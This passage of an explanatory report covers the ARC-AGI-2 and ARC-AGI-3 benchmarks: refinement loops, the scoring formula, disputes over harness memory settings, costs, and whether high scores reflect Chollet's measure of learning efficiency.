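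The fall in cost is too large for luck to explain. In July 2026 the DeepSeek model scored seven points higher than Poetiq's system had in December, at roughly 1/800 of the cost per task. Its total cost for all 120 tasks was about $5.

### How Poetiq's refinement loop works

Poetiq's system was the first with a verified score above 50%. It is a refinement loop in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a program meant to carry out the puzzle's rule. Poetiq's software runs the program on the demonstration inputs, compares the results with the correct outputs, and sends any errors back to the model, which revises the program.

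In the falling-cells puzzle from the first section, the model's first program might move every coloured cell to the bottom row. That gives the right output for pairs 1 and 2. But in pair 3, the 5 and the 1 are in the same column, so they land on the same cell and the 5 disappears. The software reports that the middle cell of the first column should be 5 but is empty. The model can work out from this that falling cells have to stack.

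A program can fit every demonstration and still get the test output wrong, so the system runs the cycle several times independently and chooses an answer by vote.

Greenblatt's 2024 system used the same idea, but it relied on thousands of first guesses and gave GPT-4o only one round of corrections. Poetiq had a much stronger model. Chollet and colleagues point out that a loop like this helps only if the underlying model already knows enough about the type of task, and that each loop they have seen is built for a particular type.

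The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. On 120 tasks, that is about 28 more puzzles solved for an extra $3,600, or about $130 per additional puzzle. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

GPT-5.2 reached almost the same score later that month for $1.90, without a loop around it or the ability to run code. In the autumn, Gemini 3 Pro by itself had slightly beaten Berman's system at less than a thirtieth of the cost. In both cases, outside software reached a high score first, and a new model soon did about as well much more cheaply.

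Part of the reason may be that reasoning models do some of the refining themselves. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 writing, partway through a puzzle, that it would check a point at row 9, column 15, and another time that its solution might not meet all the constraints. They expect AI companies to build more general refinement loops into their services.

### How the scores compare with people's

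When AI passed the average tester depends on which estimate of the human score is right. Poetiq's 54% on 5 December 2025 was one point above the 53% that *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* derives from the published chart. That difference is about one puzzle, so the result was closer to a tie. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored clearly above the 53%, the official 60% and the 66% from the technical paper. So the average tester led the best AI systems for between eight and eleven months.

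The panel line of 100% is much harder to reach because it pools the successes of many people, and no individual is known to have solved the whole semi-private set. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, 18 puzzles short of that line. Chen's contest entry fell 10.5 puzzles short on the private set, which is as hard for people as the semi-private set. Noemon, a company whose system puts a refinement loop around Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported an unverified 92.5% on public tasks in April 2026.

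The high scores also make it look more likely that people did poorly because many tasks need an idea that most people don't happen to have in the time available. The essay also considers another explanation, that many tasks have more than one reasonable answer, so even a perfect solver would have to guess. If that were true of most tasks, no system should get anywhere near 91%, unless it had learned the designers' preferences from the public puzzles. Some ambiguous tasks may remain, and in a later comment the essay's author predicts that no system will ever score above 95%.

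## What does the interactive third version test, and why did models start near zero?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The leading AI models scored below 1% at launch and about 30% by late July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% from November. The early models misunderstood the games, but the scoring formula also gave them lower scores than a count of finished levels would have.

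### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3's games, players get information only by acting and watching what happens, whereas a grid puzzle shows it all at once. The Foundation built 135 of these games, which it calls environments: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Each has at least six levels, which the player must finish in order.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the environment, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Clicking gives the player 4,096 possible moves per turn, compared with four for the arrow keys (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*).

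People and models get the same short prompt, which tells them that they are playing a game and should win it. They also learn which controls work, but nothing else. The designers assumed only Core Knowledge and avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each environment has a four-character code, because a descriptive name might give away its aim. The designers also checked whether one program could solve two environments and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the environments were probably too similar.

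### A first game of ls20

The public environment ls20 opens on a floor surrounded by walls. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an orange and blue block on the floor and a small white and grey plus sign some way off. Above the block is a black box containing a blue shape. A larger blue shape is in a corner of the screen, which also shows a yellow bar and three small red squares.

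Only the arrow keys work. When the player presses "up", the block moves up one tile and the yellow bar gets shorter, so the player controls the block and the bar probably shows how many moves are left. The red squares turn out to be lives.

The box looks like a place to go, and its lower edge is five steps away. But the shape inside it doesn't quite match the one in the corner, which is twice as large and turned on its side. The corner shape changes when the player steps onto the plus sign, six steps from the start. Once the two shapes match, the player can enter the box and finish the level.

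Later levels add complications in the preview version that Rudakov and colleagues describe. The second level has objects that refill the move counter, the third requires the right colour as well as the right shape, and the eighth shows only part of the map. The final version has seven levels, and 6 of 13 human testers finished all of them.

*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities its environments test. Exploration means acting to get information, like the first press of the "up" key. Modelling means turning what happened into a rule that predicts what will happen next, such as "the plus sign changes the corner shape". Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being told, in this case bringing a matching shape to the box. Planning and execution means finding a route that goes past the plus sign and reaches the box before the moves run out, and changing it if something unexpected happens.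 The test doesn't score these abilities separately, so a player who never guesses the goal and one who can't plan a route may both get zero.

### The 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize tried out the format in July and August 2025. Entrants had 30 days to develop a program on three public games, including ls20, and ARC Prize then ran it on three hidden ones. It received 12 entries and tested eight. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives these results, with an early version of the score that compares a program's moves with people's:

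| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the screens it has visited | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the screens it has visited | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won with a small neural network that learned as it played. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what it could click. The three hidden games had eight to ten levels each, and it completed 18 levels, at least 60% of the total. It did this by trying a very large number of moves, with hardly any understanding of the games.

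The contest ranked entries by levels finished, so Fluxonian, which used GPT-4.1, placed well down the list. It solved five hidden levels in about 4,000 moves per game. Rudakov and colleagues, who built the third-placed entry, found that a program pressing buttons at random solved six in 4,000 moves per game. But Fluxonian's efficiency score was the second highest in the contest, so it must have solved at least some levels in relatively few moves.

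ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search. For the final version, the designers ran random players on each environment for up to a million moves and aimed for levels that random play would beat no more than once in 10,000 tries. They allowed a higher success rate on first levels, which serve as tutorials. For example, random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

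### How the score counts moves

The final score, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a system finishes and how many moves it takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason at length or write code between moves without losing points.

Each level has its own human baseline. ARC Prize ranks the people who finished the level on their first play by number of moves, and takes the person in the middle. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the middle two, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The calculation is:

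```
level score       = (human baseline / agent's moves)²,  at most 115%

environment score = (1 × level 1 score + 2 × level 2 score + ... + n × level n score)
                    / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

total score       = average of all environment scores
```

An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

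Suppose ten people try a level and five of them finish it, in 14, 17, 20, 31 and 60 moves. The baseline is 20. An agent that needs 40 moves gets (20/40)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 moves gets 4%.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best person's move count, 17 in this example, so the same 40-move agent would have scored 18%. Each level's score was capped at 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026. Under the old baseline, an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the lowest number of moves impossible to match. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

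Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. In an environment with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. A separate cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others faster than people do. These are some possible results in such an environment:

| Levels finished | Moves compared with the baseline | Environment score |
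|---|---|---|
| All six | The same | 100% |
| All six | Twice as many | 25% |
| All six | Five times as many | 4% |
| First three | The same | 29% |
| First three | Twice as many | 7% |
| First only | The same | 4.8% |
| First only | Three times as many | 0.5% |

### Is the formula too harsh?

momom2, who called the launch comparison p-hacking, also objected that squaring punishes slower play for no good reason. Together with the extra weight on hard levels, it makes the score informative mainly when a system is already close to human performance. At the bottom of the scale, this is clearly true. A score of 0.5% could come from a model that finishes the first level of every environment slowly, or from one that finishes it at human speed in a tenth of them and fails everywhere else.

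People also score well below 100% on average. In the example with ten people, the five who finished would average 77%, and counting the five who failed as zeros lowers the average to 38%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from ARC Prize's published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The designers reply that without squaring, an agent that took twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit, and the score would hardly separate good play from mediocre play. They also wanted brute force to count for less. The preview contest is a strong argument for counting moves, because StochasticGoose would have scored at least 60% on completion rate alone, after about a quarter of a million moves of trial and error. But it doesn't show that squaring is the right way to count them. Publishing the completion rate next to the score would have answered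 most of the criticism.

The limit on moves is less obvious but could matter more. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the human number of moves on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect as negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a stopped model can't go on to later levels, where it might use what it has learned. In the extreme case, a model could use six times the human number of moves to explore the first of six levels, then match the human number on the other five. It would score 95% without the cut-off and zero with it. Human testers had a time limit, but the published protocol mentions no limit on their moves.

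### The launch scores

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave a single score of 0.26% for the leading AI models. A version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated after the scoring change gives semi-private scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

The strict formula alone doesn't explain scores this low. If every environment had six levels, a model that finished only the first level of each, in as many moves as the baseline, would score nearly 5%. So the launch models either failed most of the tutorial levels or took several times as many moves as people did.

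### What went wrong in 160 replays

In May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of how two newer models had failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. Foundation staff collected 160 replays from the public environments and wrote down a winning strategy for each one. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with these strategies, and a person checked the findings.

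The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the environment cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the top left. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the environments for games they knew from their training data. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. In other runs, models compared the environments to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The designers had tried to avoid any similarity to existing games, so these comparisons were nearly always misleading.

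The third error was finishing a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 moves, which its score suggests was about a third more than the baseline. It wrongly treated a click as teleporting its character, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required matching and pushing shapes. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never finished it. Its score for the environment was 2.04%, although it had finished one of the seven levels.

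ARC Prize also observed that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but moved on to others. Part of this difference may come from the method. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the researchers used a special mode that prompted it to describe how it interpreted the game. Having to explain itself may well have led it to list more ideas.

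The study doesn't compare the models' errors with people's. Many human testers also got stuck after a good start, and some of them may have won a first level by luck too. The gap between people and models at launch shows that people recovered from wrong ideas far more often, but it doesn't show that they had fewer wrong ideas.

### Could the models see the game?

People see each frame as a picture, but OpenAI notes that models in the official test receive it as text. GPT-4 had lost track of shapes in much smaller grids written this way. One frame has 4,096 cells, which is about Bober-Irizar's rough limit for o3, and every move produces at least one more frame.

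In October 2026, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. When the frame was a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and 12 with a picture plus a description of the objects. Banwait concludes that perception was the bottleneck.

This result comes from a single trial of one model on one level. Banwait also reports that the model finished in six moves when it could write Python code, which seems too few, because the paper's own measurements put the plus sign six steps from the start and the player must then reach the box. On a harder level of ls20, the model failed with screenshots alone and succeeded when it also had a written explanation of what each object did, which is much of what a player is supposed to discover.

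*ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that reading the frames can't be the limiting factor, because the same models solved some environments through the same interface when they had the right software around them. But such software can also help a model interpret the frames, so this doesn't rule out Banwait's explanation. The replays are better evidence that perception wasn't the only problem, because Opus 4.7 correctly saw the container turn and the paint pour but still didn't know how to use what it saw.

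### From 1.5% to 30% in eight weeks

| Date | Model | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, high setting | 30.16% |

Opus 4.8 was the first of these models to pass 1%, in a run that cost about $10,000. ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.8 treated the screen as a system of objects, while Opus 4.7 had treated it more as a picture. Opus 4.8 did well on early levels but still committed to wrong intermediate goals.

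The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then became the first leading model to finish a whole environment in a verified test, and puts the cost of the full evaluation at close to $20,000. If that covers the 55 semi-private environments, it comes to about $360 each. ARC Prize had paid its human testers less than $20 per environment. The 7.8% score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI disputed it because of the memory settings in the official test. Under the same conditions, the model scored 13.3% on the public environments, which the designers meant to be easier than the hidden ones.

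ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public environments that no model had beaten. A system would match its 30% score by finishing every level in about 1.8 times as many moves as the baseline, or by finishing only the first half of each environment in roughly as many moves as a human. That score was still below OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, though that estimate is for the public environments.

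Anthropic didn't explain the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests reinforcement learning and specially labelled training data as plausible causes. The formula may also make the improvement in play look larger than it was. A system that already finished every level could raise its score twentyfold, for example from 1.5% to 30%, by cutting its moves to a little under a quarter of the previous number.

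## How much of a score belongs to the software around the model?

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 environments with one official harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that sends a model its observations, stores its notes and history, and passes on its moves. Researchers can estimate how much the harness and the model each contribute by changing the harness and keeping the model the same. Most of the difference seems to come from memory. A model can score very poorly if the harness deletes what it has learned, but a model that can't work out the game will score poorly even with good memory.

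### What the first official harness deleted

The argument over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the semi-private set in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened on each turn. The harness sent the model the current frame as text. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a reply that ended with a move. The harness made the move and kept the reply, but deleted the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not that reasoning, so it had to interpret the game again.

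The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame had 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 37 moves for one tutorial level, so a model could easily lose the start of a game before it reached the third level. It would also lose anything it had learned from the deleted messages unless it had repeated it in later replies.

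OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, so the model loses detail but not everything. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, it finished all six levels.

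The score squares move efficiency, so finishing the same levels in 59% of the moves would have been enough to produce this rise. The 38.3% is also not comparable with the official 7.8%, which is for the semi-private set. Comparing them makes the gain look nearly fivefold. The same problem affects OpenAI's claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5, whose 30.2% is a semi-private score. Scores can't be reliably converted between the sets, since the Foundation's paper and ARC Prize's testing policy contradict each other even on which set is harder.

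### One setup for everyone, or each model as people use it

The Foundation wanted its official leaderboard to measure systems that nobody had prepared for the test. It argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a future AGI shouldn't need people to build it special help for each new task. So it gave every model the same prompt and no tools. It did tell each model in the prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could keep its plans by writing them down.

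The Foundation's main worry was that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. As an extreme case, it released a program that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public environments, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the environment TR87, up from zero without it. On BP35, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

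This is a good argument against judging models by harnesses designed for the games, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning or compaction, which OpenAI had built for general use. OpenAI argued that scores from a generic harness reflect the harness's settings as well as the model, and that tests should use the settings customers get. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position, because human testers had no notepad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

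Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general API settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs. The common setup may not have been equal either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

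### Two official scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize began to publish two scores. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide what to write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company designed for its own model. These are the semi-private results:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
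|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7%, harness not stated | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

The Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later pairs of scores come from Faisal, who gives only the Standard score for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't name the harness. It is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, since it is so far above the Standard one.

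The Provider Adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to rank the models. The Standard scores still separate them, partly by how well each model takes notes. They also give the stricter comparison with people. Astra's 62.7% was well above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester on the public environments, so a model had probably passed the average tester within six months of the test's release, even without its maker's memory features.

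Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months without the Provider Adapter, so the article's title overstates the harness's role.

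### What Astra's runs cost, and how it played

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
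| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Every run cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The best run averaged about $342 for each of the 55 environments, or 27 times the $12.78 before bonuses that ARC Prize paid people per attempt.

The Provider Adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every level. On games solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. More reasoning hardly changed scores with the Provider Adapter, but generally raised them a lot with the Standard harness.

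With no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 61.5 points higher with the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness. If the model did no private reasoning in those runs, the adapter had none to preserve, which suggests that the deleted history was a bigger problem than the lost reasoning. Astra may have done better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort because the harness keeps thinking written in the visible reply.

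With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves in 96% of cases than the median person who finished the level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once leading models had worked out the rules, they tended to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra also wrote unusually compact notes. In one game it recorded `P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, meaning the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In another, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` as a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in the right order. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar but less precise notes.

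### Which part of the memory mattered

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested them separately on four games with another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model scored 63 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. When the prompt still invited the model to take notes, summarising old turns instead of deleting them closed 86% of that gap, with no private reasoning carried over. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and restoring the reasoning closed the rest.

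Notes and retained reasoning therefore seem to serve much the same purpose, and a model needs at least one of them. But Lencevicius ran each setup only once per game, so the percentages are rough.

A larger experiment shows why deleting history can be so harmful. Lencevicius had a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, play short artificial episodes in which it saw a fact early and needed it later. When the harness had deleted the fact and the model couldn't look it up again, it chose the right option out of ten in 15 of 200 episodes, no better than guessing. When it could look the fact up, it was right in all 200. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can often rediscover a forgotten rule by experimenting, but the extra moves lower its score.

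Deleting history also cost 2.9 to 4 times as much per episode as keeping all of it, although it used fewer tokens. AI companies charge less for text their systems have just processed, and cutting off the start of a conversation loses much of that discount. This may be one reason Astra's Standard runs were so expensive.

### Systems built for the games

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) went well beyond memory settings in *PRO-LONG*, giving coding agents a log of every frame and move, which the agents could search by writing code. A GPT-5.5 agent averaged 41.2% on the public environments with the log and 24.0% without it.

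The log helped only when the agent could search it or run code. When GPT-5.5 could only open the log, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the fully equipped agent without a log. Text search raised the score to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%. The benefit also depended on the game. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent scored 100% with the log and 34.2% without it. In games where the current screen shows nearly everything that matters, the log made little difference.

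ARC Prize also tried Astra in this harness. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving guards, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, since human testers couldn't run code.

NVIDIA (2026) connected the games to AVO, a coding agent it had developed to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With Claude Opus 5, it finished all 183 levels of the public environments and scored 100%. NVIDIA presents this as a rise from 30%, but 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private set, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

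AVO was not the only system with a top score. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists three systems with scores of 99% or more on the public games, at total costs of $400 to $2,986. The cheapest writes a working model of each game in Python and uses it to plan. The scores are self-reported, and the developers could study the public games beforehand.

Tufa Labs had to play hidden games in the contest. Its entry, the Duck, had a 27-billion-parameter model play by writing Python in a live session, and won the first milestone prize in June 2026. ARC Prize reports that the team's handmade tools hurt performance, and that the gains came from better models and from letting the model see the board as a picture. Like the official harness, the Duck deleted its oldest messages, but Lencevicius points out that it also carried a structured note of the model's ideas about the rules and the goal from turn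 to turn. Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56% on the private set.

### What the model still has to supply

A harness can save what a model has found out and give it tools for calculating and checking. It doesn't provide the right idea about an unfamiliar game unless a person has put that idea into the software. In May 2026 the Foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent program, to the public environments. OpenClaw had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2%.

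Models can do some of the engineering themselves, but not reliably. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build 27 harnesses without human help, test them on five public games, and revise them twice. On the 20 other public games, the harnesses scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum. The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 on the other 20, a gain small enough to be chance. Harnesses developed with human guidance had already reached 100% on the public set with some leading models, so there was room to improve.

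Results on BP35, the environment where the Duke harness made no difference to Opus 4.6, suggest how much a better model can add. Fox and colleagues, also at Duke, later ran PRO-LONG with Claude Fable 5 and reached 97.4% on the 25 public environments, counting the better of two runs for some games. A zero on any one environment would have limited the average to 96%, so Fable 5 must have made some progress on BP35, though the game was still hard and cost $298 to run. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because the harness had probably changed too, each game allowed up to 2,000 moves, and Fable 5 came out after the public games.

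## Do high scores show the ability the puzzles were meant to test?

By late 2026 AI systems had scored above 90% on hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. These scores show that the systems can work out rules they haven't seen before, at least in a format they know well. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns, and the scores don't show this because they don't account for how much the system knew and practised beforehand.

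### Chollet's formula for intelligence

In his 2019 paper, Chollet turned his definition of intelligence into a formula. In words, it reads:

```
intelligence = average, over all tasks in the scope, of

   value × skill × sum, over successful curricula, of

        probability of the curriculum × generalisation difficulty
        ---------------------------------------------------------
                         priors + experience
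```

| Part | Meaning | In ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The range of tasks that the comparison covers | Grid puzzles that need only Core Knowledge |
| Value | How much the tester cares about each task | The same for every task |
| Skill | The level of performance that counts as success | Every cell of every test output correct |
| Curriculum | One possible course of training on the task | The same few demonstrations for everyone |
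| Generalisation difficulty | How much of the solution goes beyond what the system began with and the simplest program that fits its training | Unknown |
| Priors | How much of the solution the system had at the start | Core Knowledge, in theory |
| Experience | How much relevant new information the training gave it | A few demonstrations, in theory |

Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by program length, each as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If the falling-cells puzzle had only its first two pairs, the simplest program that fits them might move every coloured cell to the bottom row. That program would fail on a test with two cells in one column, and the extra code needed to stack them would count as generalisation difficulty.

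Suppose two systems solve the same task, whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. System A starts with 20 bits of the solution, gets 30 from the demonstrations and has to find the other 50 itself. Its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. System B was trained on similar puzzles, so it starts with 80 bits, gets 10 from the demonstrations and has to find only 10. Its fraction is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. A's correct answer therefore counts nine times as much as B's under Chollet's formula, although the leaderboard gives each system one point.

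### Why the leaderboard shows only accuracy and cost

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and AI companies don't publish everything their models trained on. Chollet thought in 2019 that measuring prior knowledge fully would be impractical, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar knowledge, so that accuracy could stand in for efficiency. That works reasonably well for comparing two people, but less well for comparing a person with a language model trained on a large part of the internet, possibly including thousands of pages about these puzzles.

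He also suggested a closer measure, in which a solver would request new test inputs one at a time, get feedback on each answer, and be scored on how much feedback it needed before it was reliably right. The grid puzzles never worked this way. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because its score counts the moves a player makes while learning a game, but the score still doesn't account for what the model learned before the game began.

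The Foundation added cost as a measure of efficiency when it released ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder reports that this was partly to expose brute-force search. Chollet's formula for intelligence doesn't include computing, although he listed it as a possible addition, along with time, energy and risk. Ranking systems by cost can even favour the wrong one. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles will probably need less reasoning for the next one, so it will look more efficient on the leaderboard, even though the formula would rate it as less intelligent because of that practice.

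### How to practise for hidden puzzles

Hidden test sets stop a model from memorising the answers, but they don't stop a company from training it on the same kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. The model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Software checks the answers. For example, it can run a proposed program on the demonstrations.
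4. The company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the cycle with the improved model.

The loop could produce millions of puzzles, so most hidden tasks would resemble something in the training data, and the model would have little left to work out. Chollet had hoped to prevent this in 2019 by choosing tasks that were hard to generate artificially.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that builds each puzzle from a layout, a rule for selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For instance, it can place markers inside and outside a hollow rectangle, select the ones inside and turn them green. Changing one of these parts gives a new puzzle. The researchers produced 1,600 puzzles this way and found faults in only 6.2% of them, which they corrected by hand.

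Chollet and colleagues believe that leading models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this broader sense. They can't tell whether the companies did this on purpose or how much it raised the scores.

### The evidence from Gemini 3

The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the standard ARC colours for 3 and 6, and the model is very unlikely to have guessed them by luck.

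So Gemini 3 had learned about ARC from its training data and recognised the format. It could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages, because the code appears in public software and papers. Its knowledge of the code therefore doesn't prove that Google generated puzzles for it to practise on. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help a model find a puzzle's rule.

A better test is to change the format and see whether the score falls. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

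Familiarity with the digits therefore seems to have added 14 points on the first test and 8 on the second. These figures would be too high if symbols are harder for a language model to process for reasons unrelated to ARC, which they may be. But a model that had practised on similar puzzles would keep much of its advantage when the digits were replaced, so the total effect of practice could be larger. The model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score without the digits, so it hadn't simply learned to handle particular strings of them.

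The strongest defence of high scores on hidden tasks is that every task has its own rule. A solver that gets 91% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks right can't have memorised their rules, so it must be finding them. But if those rules combine pieces it has practised thousands of times, its success is weak evidence of how it would cope with unfamiliar pieces. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that future designers make the hidden tasks clearly different from the public ones, which would test this directly.

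### Did the models find the intended rules?

A solver can also get the right grid for the wrong reason. The main study by Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell and others at the Santa Fe Institute, asked models to state their rules as well as draw the answers. It used the 480 test grids in ConceptARC, the 2023 collection of simpler puzzles about concepts such as inside and outside.

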